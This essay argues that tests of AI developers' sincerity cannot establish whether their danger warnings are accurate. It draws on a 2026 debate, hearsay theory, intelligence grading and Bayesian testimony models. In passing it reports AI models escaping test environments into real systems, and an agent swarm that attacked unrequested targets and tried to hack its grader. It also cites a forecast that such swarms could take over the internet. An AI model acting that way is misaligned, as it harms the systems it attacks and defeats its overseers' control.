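# Why tests of an AI developer's sincerity cannot establish whether its danger claims are true

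## The dispute over AI companies' danger warnings

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, often tell the public that their own systems could cause serious harm. These statements, or danger claims, may concern a system already on sale or one that the developer expects to build in a few years, and the harms range from cyberattacks to human extinction. The best-known danger claims come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both companies were also preparing in 2026 to sell shares on the stock market, and critics suspected that the warnings served their business interests. The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026, when the heads of several rival companies backed a call to slow AI development.

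### The events of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). Over the summer, both companies had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

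Coxon's complaint was narrower than his most famous line. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

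Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. Staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He took the phrase from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,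 agreed the same day in a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and that the company would match one of Amodei's commitments, to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay.

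By the end of the month reporters were asking about the companies' motives. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the AP asked, "What do they have to gain?" The experts, analysts and former government evaluators it interviewed thought the companies wanted to win public favour and help write their own safety rules. The AP itself pointed to the US midterm elections and to the money the companies and their investors stood to make from the upcoming share listings.

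Other sceptics, Huamani reports, see the talk of danger as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing risks, such as the use of AI in weapons. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others allege regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. They worry that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

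All of these are accusations of strategic alarm, which means making a danger claim for the benefit it brings, whether or not it is true. Some fit the facts better than others. The AP lists uncontrolled hacking by AI systems among the topics the companies would like to draw attention away from, but Amodei put a hacking incident at the centre of his essay. The accusation about the share listings is harder to dismiss, because nobody disputes that the listings were coming. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, noted that OpenAI had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

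### From the speaker to the danger

People on both sides of this dispute are tempted to draw conclusions about AI directly from their judgments of the companies. Some may conclude that the warnings are true because the companies believe them, and others that the warnings are false because the companies profit from them.

Few people state the first inference explicitly, though some come close. Senator Bernie Sanders, announcing that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, wrote that the people who build the technology themselves "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". The word "admit" implies that what they say is true. But Sanders did not say that the admission proves the threat, and he may have meant only that it justifies precaution. Hopkins (2026), in the newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, calls Hubinger's public agreement with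 Coxon the most important fact in the story, more important than the resignation, and stresses that nobody at Anthropic denied what Coxon had said. He does not draw the inference either, and advises readers to watch what the companies and Washington do next.

*Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (Ahmadzai, 2026), published in Foreign Policy In Focus, is a clearer example of the second inference. Atal Ahmadzai argues that concern for human welfare does not drive the alarm at all, and that the idea of AI "going rogue" lets companies escape blame by presenting the machine as an independent agent. He treats this motive as a reason to doubt the warning as well as the people who issue it. He does not deny that an OpenAI test model breached another company's servers in July, but he objects to how the event is described and attributes it to flawed protocols, unchecked competition and weak regulation.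 If he is right about the causes, further breaches remain quite possible, so his argument challenges one account of the danger without showing that the danger is absent.

President Donald Trump went further and dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. Like critics who allege a profit motive, he combined a claim about motive with a claim that the warnings are false.

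Critics can attack a company's motive for warning of danger without inferring that the warning is false. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". This remark is about the warning's effect on Anthropic's sales, and it could be entirely fair even if the risk were real.

Several writers refuse to infer whether the warnings are true from whether the companies are sincere. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, describe a public split between people who think AI may kill everyone, people who think the AI bosses are out to fool everyone, and people who don't know. They propose a fourth camp for people who suspect both, since the two are "not mutually exclusive". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine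 but still objects to letting the industry police itself. By contrast, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects as clearly false the stories that the alarm is a corporate strategy.

A statement of 14 September from the digital rights group Fight for the Future, *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), quotes the group's director, Evan Greer, as saying that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say". Greer also says that the technology they are building is dangerous and that Congress should regulate it strictly. These views are consistent if the case for the danger does not rest on the billionaires' own warnings, which her distrust also covers. She points instead to the harm that AI companies have already done and to independent experts, researchers and affected communities. She wants lawmakers to listen to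 those people, and to avoid rules that undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies.

### How people test a developer's sincerity

Sincerity is the match between what a speaker says and what the speaker believes. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so people who want to know whether a developer believes its own danger claim look for outward signs. These sincerity tests are the usual ones:

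- A developer that believes its warning should be willing to bear costs for it, such as lost revenue or a delayed product.
- It should say the same thing from one year to the next, and the same thing to investors as to legislators.
- Its private messages and internal presentations should agree with its public statements.
- Some of the employees who know the work best should leave over the danger, above all when leaving costs them money.
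- The rules that it proposes should bind the developer itself as well as its competitors.

The evidence that AI developers make sacrifices for safety is mixed. OpenAI had paused some training, and Altman conceded that shifting focus to safety would require a sacrifice. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story, he thought this was worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies develop AI responsibly. That confidence also has commercial value, which makes the sacrifice harder to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's worry did not extend to delaying Anthropic's share listing. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. That may be a merit of the plan, but proposing a plan that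 requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of his conviction.

Amodei's record over time is stronger evidence of sincerity. Alexander traces Amodei's concern to October 2013, when Amodei took part in a long recorded discussion of strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race between AI companies. Critics who look at conduct over a shorter span see less consistency. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies published warnings that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public.

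Private material is scarcer. Alexander cites a *New Yorker* account of a presentation to OpenAI's executives by Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired. Hedley outlined how the company might prevent a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI laboratories. The audience was internal, so the presentation can hardly have been publicity.

Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he resigned, according to Alexander. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million. These departures are evidence mainly that the people who left were sincere. Coxon's sincerity is also some evidence of what his colleagues believed, because he had worked with them, but he resigned in protest at their companies' conduct.

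Some of the proposed rules would bind Anthropic. The company asks in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that all frontier developers publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. It notes that California and New York already require much of the disclosure it recommends. Other proposals would loosen a constraint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that rival companies can coordinate. Sacks objects to the scrutiny of open-weight models, which would fall mainly on firms other than Anthropic.

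A critic and a defender could keep exchanging points like these for a long time, but every point concerns the people who issue the warning. To understand the warning itself, one has to go back to its text.

### What a danger claim contains

Amodei's essay is a useful example because, unusually, it contains all five parts that a danger claim can have. He opens with the benefits he expects from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He then says two developments have convinced him that the industry must slow down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Finally, he makes a prediction, names a sum of money and proposes a plan.

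Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident is a reported observation. He writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them, and that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. These statements are already true or false, and investigators can use logs to settle them. But when he says that the swarm essentially acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", he is interpreting what it did, and someone could accept every entry in the logs and still dispute the phrase.

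Amodei's next claim is about present capability. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since "roughly this summer", mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. This claim, too, is already true or false, but it is harder to check because it covers both the speed of progress and its cause, and progress might have sped up for some other reason.

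Amodei forecasts that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, as badly misaligned as the one in the incident, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Counting from the essay's date, that means between March and September 2027. A forecast becomes true or false only when its time comes, and because this one says "could", it may not be settled even then. If no takeover has happened by September 2027, Amodei can fairly reply that he was describing what a swarm would be able to do, and that safeguards prevented it. News coverage can also drop the forecast's qualifications. In the summary line of *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei warns that swarms could take over the internet "as soon as six months from now", but the line omits the twelve-month end of the range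 and the assumption about misalignment.

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is a different type of forecast, because a single outcome can't show that a probability of 10% was wrong, whether or not extinction occurs. We can only judge the estimate by how well it fits the evidence available when he made it. In an interview that Samrat X and Sharma quote, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10% not unreasonable but also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

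Amodei then estimates that the botnet could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". If such a botnet appears, people can check this estimate against the actual losses. If none appears, they can only compare it with the cost of past attacks and outages. The estimate could also be wrong even if the forecast is right, because a botnet might spread as far as Amodei fears but do a tenth of the damage, or ten times as much.

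Finally, Amodei recommends a policy in three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic is committing to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it. A sequel followed within three months. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the sequel's five proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

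A recommendation can be wise or foolish, but it is not true or false in the way that the other parts are. It does rest on factual beliefs, which could be mistaken. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He also writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time. The recommendation also rests on values, such as how much delay in curing diseases one would accept for a given reduction in risk, and a person can agree with Amodei about every fact and still weigh those differently. Fight for the Future accepts that AI is dangerous and wants somebody else to write the rules.

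Many danger claims have fewer parts. Hubinger's post contains a forecast and a frank report on the state of alignment research, but no plan. The July employee statement contains a warning about the future and a request to the US government. It starts from the observation that leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". That observation is true if the companies believe this, even if they are far from automating AI research.

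The same gap appears throughout the dispute. If a developer passed every sincerity test, and no reasonable person could doubt that it believed its own warning, how much would that raise the probability that its reports, measurements, predictions and estimates are correct? And how much should such proof count compared with direct technical evaluation, which means testing the system, or the evidence about it, for the danger?

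## Sincerity and accuracy as separate properties of a warning

A warning is accurate if things are as it describes them, and sincere if the person giving it believes it. It can be either one without the other. Ordinary vocabulary blurs this difference. Pocius (2020), in *Truthfulness*, points out that people use "truthful" more or less as a synonym for "honest", although being truthful implies some further concern with the truth.

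The British philosopher Bernard Williams based his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) on the ideas of sincerity and accuracy. The book begins with a tension in modern culture. People are determined not to be fooled and look behind appearances for "the real structures and motives", but many of them also doubt that there is any truth to find. The book is mainly about what Williams calls the virtues of truth, the qualities people show when they want to know the truth, find it out and tell it to others.

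In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Bernard Williams names two virtues of truth, Accuracy and Sincerity. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Accuracy is the habit of investigating carefully and weighing the evidence before accepting a belief, and Sincerity is the habit of telling other people what one really believes. Williams imagines a small early society without writing, whose members depend on one another for reports such as "here comes a bear". They need the lookout to have looked properly and to say what he saw.

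Sincerity and accuracy are virtues of people, whereas truth, as Williams notes, is a property of sentences. A speaker can therefore have both virtues and still say something false. The reviewer objects to Williams with a case in which whatever the lookout takes for a bear is really an enemy fighter in a convincing bear suit. The lookout has taken as much care as anyone could ask and says what he thinks, but there is no bear. The reviewer adds that the false warning still works, since everybody runs from someone dangerous. It would work less well if the villagers had a defence that was effective only against bears.

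Accuracy in Williams's sense is closer to competence, meaning how well a source's beliefs on a subject follow the facts. Care usually improves competence, but even careful people may have little of it on a hard enough subject. Lowercase "accuracy" means only that a statement fits the facts, whatever the speaker's habits.

### From the fact to the statement

An invented example shows where a warning can go wrong. A developer called Larkfield announces that its new model can break into the control system of a typical water-treatment plant without human help. Behind the announcement lies a chain with four points:

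- **The fact.** The model either can do this at a typical plant or it can't.
- **The evidence.** Larkfield's engineers build ten simulated plants and let the model attack them. It gets into six.
- **The belief.** The chief executive reads a two-page summary and concludes that most real plants are at risk.
- **The statement.** She publishes the warning.

Errors can enter the warning at three steps, and the chief executive can lie only at the last, when she states what she believes. The first step is from the fact to the evidence. The simulated plants may lack the alarms and night staff of real ones, so that six successes out of ten overstate the danger. Or the engineers may have stopped each attack after an hour, when a real attacker would have had weeks, so that the result understates it. The second step is from the evidence to her belief. She may forget that the six plants ran outdated software,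 or accept the summary too readily because it suits the company to have such a powerful model. The latter would be motivated reasoning, which means reaching a belief partly because it is welcome or useful, without noticing.

A sincerity test checks only that last link. If Larkfield delays the model at great expense, or if its private messages match its announcement, we learn that the chief executive probably meant what she said, but nothing directly about the alarms, the one-hour limit or the outdated software. A leaked message that contained the engineers' results would also be evidence about the danger, but only because of the results, which would be just as informative if the engineers had published them.

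The audience has to infer the speaker's belief from the statement, and then the fact from the belief. Lawyers have studied these two inferences closely because of the rule against hearsay, which generally bars using a statement made outside court to prove what it asserts. *Triangulating Hearsay* (Tribe, 1974) draws them as a triangle, with the speaker's words or conduct, the speaker's belief, and the outside fact at the corners. The first inference can fail because the speaker was ambiguous or insincere, and the second because the speaker misperceived or misremembered the fact. Cross-examination could expose any of these four problems, but a court can't cross-examine an absent speaker.

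In Larkfield's case, it is easy to overlook that "can break into" is ambiguous. It might mean the model succeeds nearly every time, or that it succeeded once in a hundred attempts. A chief executive who means the weaker claim may be entirely sincere and still leave her audience believing the stronger one.

Tribe's main example is a sincerity test. In 1971 the US government planned a nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska, over the strong disapproval of the state's governor. James Schlesinger, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. Suppose someone in a later lawsuit offers the trip as evidence that the government took adequate precautions. Tribe argues that this inference depends on Schlesinger's beliefs, even though the trip looks like direct, physical evidence that the blast was reasonably safe. A man doesn't take his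 children somewhere he thinks they might die, but Schlesinger was apparently trying to calm public fears, so the trip may not have shown what he believed. Even if it did, he may have misread or forgotten some of the relevant data.

Schlesinger was offering reassurance and AI developers offer alarm, but the structure is the same. An employee who gives up a fortune to resign over the danger has also backed a claim with action. The resignation can be very good evidence that the employee believes the claim. It is evidence of the danger itself only through that belief, and so is open to every error on the downward side of the triangle, from belief to fact. Temple Law School's *Hearsay*, which advises trial lawyers on attacking such evidence, treats this as a separate line of attack, because a clear and sincere statement is useful only if the speaker's perception and memory were sound.

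Tribe considers a strict behaviourist's objection that nobody needs to reason about beliefs, because one can count how often statements of a certain kind turn out to be true. He doubts that this view is coherent, but also argues that it would change little. How often the statements are true still depends on the speaker's eyesight, use of language and tendency to lie, so information about these remains relevant. Larkfield's audience would also struggle to find enough similar warnings to count.

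### Four possible cases

A company can believe a false claim or disbelieve a true one, so Larkfield's warning could be sincere and true, sincere and false, strategic and true, or strategic and false. A warning is "strategic" here only if the company wants the benefit of it but does not believe it. A company that believes its warning and also benefits from it counts as sincere.

| | The model can break into typical plants | The model cannot |
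|---|---|---|
| **Sincere:** Larkfield believes the warning | The tests were realistic, and the company reports what it concluded from them. | The simulated plants lacked ordinary alarms, and nobody at the company noticed. |
| **Strategic:** Larkfield does not believe the warning | Executives privately dismiss the test result as a fluke but publish it to impress investors. The result was sound. | Executives know that the attacks failed and invent the danger to win a law that would burden a competitor. |

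A perfect sincerity test would show whether Larkfield's executives believe their warning, but the manager of a water plant needs to know whether the warning is true. If the model can break into the plant's control system, she should disconnect the system from the internet even if the executives don't believe what they are saying. If it can't, their sincerity doesn't make the work worth doing.

Whether Larkfield was sincere does matter for other decisions. A legislator deciding whether to let Larkfield help write safety rules, or whether to believe its next announcement, has good reason to care whether it lied in this one, even if what it said happened to be true. Sincerity may also be some evidence that a warning is accurate, since a competent company will believe true things more often than false ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how competent the company is.

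People tend to forget the two mixed cases, in which a warning is sincere but false or insincere but true. Someone who thinks only of honest experts and lying salesmen is considering just the top left and bottom right, where sincerity and truth go together. If those were the only possibilities, a sincerity test would also establish whether a warning was true.

### How intelligence officers and psychologists draw the line

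Intelligence officers often have to use reports from people they can't question again and have some reason to distrust. During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code, which NATO still uses, to grade such reports. An officer gives each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025). The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the officer cannot judge. A report marked A3 comes from a completely reliable source and is possibly true.

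Under the instructions, officers choose the letter, which grades the source, independently of the number, which grades the report, because a source's reliability doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. If Larkfield had an excellent record but made an entirely new claim that officers could not compare with anything, the proper grade would be A6.

The code's letter, however, combines honesty with ability and past results. The version in the U.S. Army's *Human Intelligence Collector Operations* (2006), which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, reserves an A for sources about whose "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency" there is no doubt and who have always been reliable. An honest but incompetent source and a competent but dishonest one could both receive a D. Proof that a source is sincere would remove one of the doubts that keep it from an A, but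 it would not resolve the others or change the number.

Even trained people find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Kelly and colleagues cite 1968 research in which officers mostly chose matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. A 1978 study suggested that officers may let the source's reliability influence how they judge the information, but not the reverse. More recently, Mandel and others asked analysts to judge the accuracy of the same graded reports on two occasions. The analysts' answers were more consistent when the grades agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they conflicted, as in A5 or E1. The samples were small, but the finding is relevant to AI warnings because a sincere developer with weak evidence would also receive conflicting grades.

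Psychologists drew a finer distinction within the source of a message. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) summarises an experiment that Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published that year on why audiences discount a speaker. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could change its waste disposal completely and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants learned that he had previously worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The researchers also varied whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

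The lawyer's past could lead participants to expect a knowledge bias, a distorted view of the issue. His audience could lead them to expect a reporting bias, an unwillingness to say what he really thought. Participants judged him insincere and gave his position little credit when the speech fitted an expected reporting bias. When it fitted an expected knowledge bias, they judged him sincere but still did not accept his position as valid. In both cases he persuaded them less than when he spoke against their expectations.

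A long-held concern about AI can strengthen the case for a developer's sincerity and also raise a doubt about his judgment. Dario Amodei was concerned about AI before he had a company to promote, which makes a reporting bias less likely. But a long attachment to one side of a question also led participants in the experiment to expect a knowledge bias. A critic can accept that Amodei has believed in the danger for thirteen years and still wonder whether he now interprets every new result in light of that belief. His long-held concern doesn't show that the doubt is correct, since he may have been worried because he recognized the problem early.

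Later researchers kept the distinction under other names. Wallace, Wegener and Petty separate a source's bias from its untrustworthiness. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* explains that untrustworthiness is about how likely a source is to deceive on purpose, while bias is a skewed perspective. Young and de-Wit (2025), in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, likewise allow that some biased sources are willing to lie and others sincerely hold their slanted beliefs.

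Neither kind of bias is the same as ignorance. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility*, compare expertise to the slope of a line and bias to its intercept, the fixed amount by which the whole line sits too high or too low. If *t* is the true value of something and *r* is what the source reports, then roughly

*r* = *a* + *bt*,

where *b* reflects expertise and *a* reflects bias. Their example is a used-car salesman, who knows what his cars are worth and quotes too much. Say that he adds $1,000 to every price, so that cars worth $5,000 and $15,000 become $6,000 and $16,000. A buyer who knows about the $1,000 can subtract it and recover the exact value. An honest passer-by who guesses $10,000 for both cars has nothing to gain from the sale and is no help.

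Proof of sincerity would rule out the deliberate part of *a*, but not any bias that the speaker sincerely shares, and it would have no effect on *b*. For a danger claim about a technology that does not exist yet, *b* may be the larger worry.

### Candour, calibration and good intentions

People who ask whether a company is "being honest" about AI may mean candour, which is leaving nothing relevant out, rather than sincerity. Suppose Larkfield writes that its model broke into a simulated water plant, but does not mention that this took four hundred attempts. The sentence is true, and it is sincere by the narrow definition because the company believes it, but it is misleading. Williams, however, argues that anyone who trusts a speaker's words "inevitably relies on more than what he said", and he counts misleading implications as a form of deceit. His Sincerity therefore includes much of candour.

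The usual sincerity tests are poor at catching selective statements. An executive can make the same selective statement to investors, legislators and her own staff for years and believe everything she says. Some complaints about AI companies concern this kind of candour. Sarah Shoker's objection to the talk of extinction, for example, is about what the companies emphasise, and it would stand even if they believed every word.

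A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is sincere if it is the figure he believes, but a person can sincerely give a 10% chance to events that happen half the time, or hardly ever. One could check his calibration on a long series of smaller forecasts, though skill at those might not carry over to forecasting extinction.

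Good intentions are distinct from both sincerity and accuracy. A researcher who privately puts the risk at 1% but tells a parliament 20%, hoping to get a safety law passed, is lying even though he means well. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the idea that such lies can be justified to Plato's *Republic*. Williams objects that a liar betrays the trust of the people he deceives and gains power over their choices. Conversely, an executive who publishes a warning she fully believes, but times it to do the most damage to a rival, is sincere despite her shabby motive.

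Atal Ahmadzai's attack on the companies' motives is about intentions in this sense. It could be correct even about a company that is certain its warning is true.

### When a source's intentions decide what counts as true

There is experimental evidence that a speaker's intentions affect whether people call a claim true, even when they know the facts. *The intentions of information sources can affect what information people think qualifies as true* (Handley-Miner, Pope and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies in which 1,181 participants made a total of 16,248 judgments. In both, the researchers showed people a claim together with the relevant facts, so participants didn't have to guess how accurate it was.

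The first study involved 672 American Democrats and Republicans. Each read six real scientific findings, each paired with a news report the researchers had made up. The reports followed logically from the findings but had a political slant. For example, one finding was that unsafe abortion causes between 4.7% and 13.2% of maternal deaths worldwide. The matching report said that abortion was killing mothers and caused "up to 13.2%" of maternal deaths, omitting the lower figure and the word "unsafe". Participants rated how much they thought the news outlet was trying to mislead its audience and said whether they would call the report true or false. The more they suspected an intention to mislead, the less often they called the report true (correlation −0.56). This pattern held among both Democrats and Republicans, and for every outlet and report.

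A correlation can't show which judgment influenced the other, since people may judge a report false and then infer that somebody meant to mislead them. The researchers therefore stated the intention themselves in the second study, which gave 509 participants 24 short scenarios. In one, a journalist learns that 463 people attended a politician's rally. Some participants read that he was trying to inform the public accurately, and others that he was trying to inflate the politician's popularity. He then reports an attendance of either 499 or 500. Both figures are wrong regardless of his intention.

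The odds that a participant would call the report true were about 13 times higher when the source's stated intention was to inform than when it was to deceive (95% confidence interval 8.65 to 19.92). For example, someone with a one-in-four chance of accepting the deceiver's figure would have about a four-in-five chance of accepting the same figure from the well-meaning source. Participants were also more likely to call the round number true, although 500 is further from 463 than 499 is. Handley-Miner and colleagues treat that result more cautiously because three of their preliminary studies had not found it.

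They suggest that people use "true" and "false" partly to tell others whether a source is reliable. On this explanation, a participant who calls the deceiver's 500 "false" is warning us about the journalist as well as correcting the number. It is reasonable to want to do both, but a listener may think "false" refers only to the number.

Two people who agree on everything in the logs of the Hugging Face attack could easily disagree about whether Amodei's phrase "fanatically devoted collective" is true of the agents, because one thinks he was trying to inform the public and the other thinks he was trying to frighten it. Rereading the logs would not help them settle this disagreement.

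The experiments do not show that distrust changes what people believe about the facts, because the researchers gave the participants the facts. All the participants were American adults, and each saw sources with different intentions side by side, which may have made the effect larger. Handley-Miner and colleagues chose claims that were neither exactly right nor completely wrong, and they do not expect intentions to matter for other claims. If Larkfield says that its model broke into six of ten simulated plants, and the logs show six, even people who despise the company should be willing to call the statement true.

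## How far proof of sincerity can raise the probability of a claim

A sincere warning from a source that knows its subject is evidence of danger, so disregarding sincerity altogether would be a mistake. Older writers on argument came close to recommending this. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* recounts that traditional catalogues of fallacies list both attacks on a speaker's credibility and appeals to a speaker's authority. Researchers who work with probability treat information about a source like any other evidence and can calculate its strength. For a danger claim, the calculation shows how much proof of the developer's sincerity raises the probability that the claim is true, and puts an upper limit on the increase.

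### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change the probability of a claim. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.20 is the same as odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The probability of the claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

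The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from a criminal trial in which the defendant's blood matches blood from the crime scene. The person who left the blood would certainly match, and anyone else would have a 5% chance of matching by coincidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. If the probability that the defendant left the blood was 1% before the test, the match raises it to about 17%. A juror may mistake the 5% for the chance that a matching defendant did not leave the blood, and so wrongly conclude that the defendant is 95% likely to have left it.

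A developer's warning is evidence that its system is dangerous only if the developer would be less likely to give the same warning about a safe system. Even if it would almost certainly warn the public about a dangerous system, it doesn't follow that a system it warns about is almost certainly dangerous. If it would warn just as often about a safe system, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning doesn't change the probability of danger. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, call such evidence nonprobative. They also complain that many earlier studies of witnesses confused testimony that an event happened with the event itself.

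### Three models of testimony

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* offers perhaps the simplest model of a source that one cannot fully trust. They wrote it for scientific instruments, but it also fits witnesses. The source is either fully reliable or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the facts, and the recipient doesn't know which. The report concerns a testable consequence of a hypothesis, meaning something more likely to hold if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50, the source has an even chance of being reliable, and a randomiser gives a positive report half the time. If the consequence has a probability of 3/4 when the hypothesis is true and 1/4 when it is false, a positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.625.

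In this model, learning that the source is reliable doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis until the source reports something. Similarly, learning that a thermometer works doesn't help anyone estimate the temperature until they read it.

In the trustworthiness-and-expertise model, expertise determines whether a source's beliefs are accurate or random, and trustworthiness determines whether the source says what it believes or the opposite. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) tested the model in two experiments in *The appeal to expert opinion*. They found that its predictions broadly agreed with people's ratings of how convincing a claim was once an expert had supported it.

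*A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) uses the same model to simulate an election. Its probabilities come from earlier research on what US voters expect of different sources. The first two columns of figures below are from the paper, and the last two are calculated with Bayes' rule for a claim with a starting probability of 0.20.

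| Source that supports the claim | Chance of support if the claim is true | Chance of support if it is false | Likelihood ratio | 0.20 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy expert | 0.80 | 0.22 | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| Untrustworthy expert | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

These figures are voters' expectations and may not match how sources behave. The last row is odd, because someone who knows nothing about a subject is unlikely to avoid the truth more consistently than an expert liar. But the first two rows show how much the value of trust depends on expertise. A voter who is certain that a non-expert is trustworthy still raises the probability of the claim only from 0.20 to 0.26.

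Young and de-Wit, in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, argue that models like these leave out what matters most in politics, the source's bias. They imagine a politician who keeps defending her party's disastrous policies. Listeners who only judge her less reliable or less trustworthy should expect her to be wrong again about a party policy that succeeded. But everyone would expect her to praise that policy, and so to be right. Young and de-Wit therefore give the source a bias with a direction and a strength. In their model, a wholly biased source supports its own side whatever the facts are, an unbiased expert tells the truth, and an unbiased non-expert answers at random.

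The researchers tested the model in two studies with British participants. In the first, 145 people read six short dialogues in which James tells Anne that someone expects a new government policy to help or harm their imaginary country. This source is either the head of a policy research institute or a construction worker, and may favour the government, the opposition or neither. Participants rated each source's bias and expertise, then said how confident Anne should be about the policy. The researchers entered these ratings into the model without adjusting it to fit the answers. Its predictions correlated with individual answers at 0.61 and accounted for 95% of the variation between the average answers in different conditions. Partisans were more persuasive when they spoke against their own side, which neither of the older models can explain.

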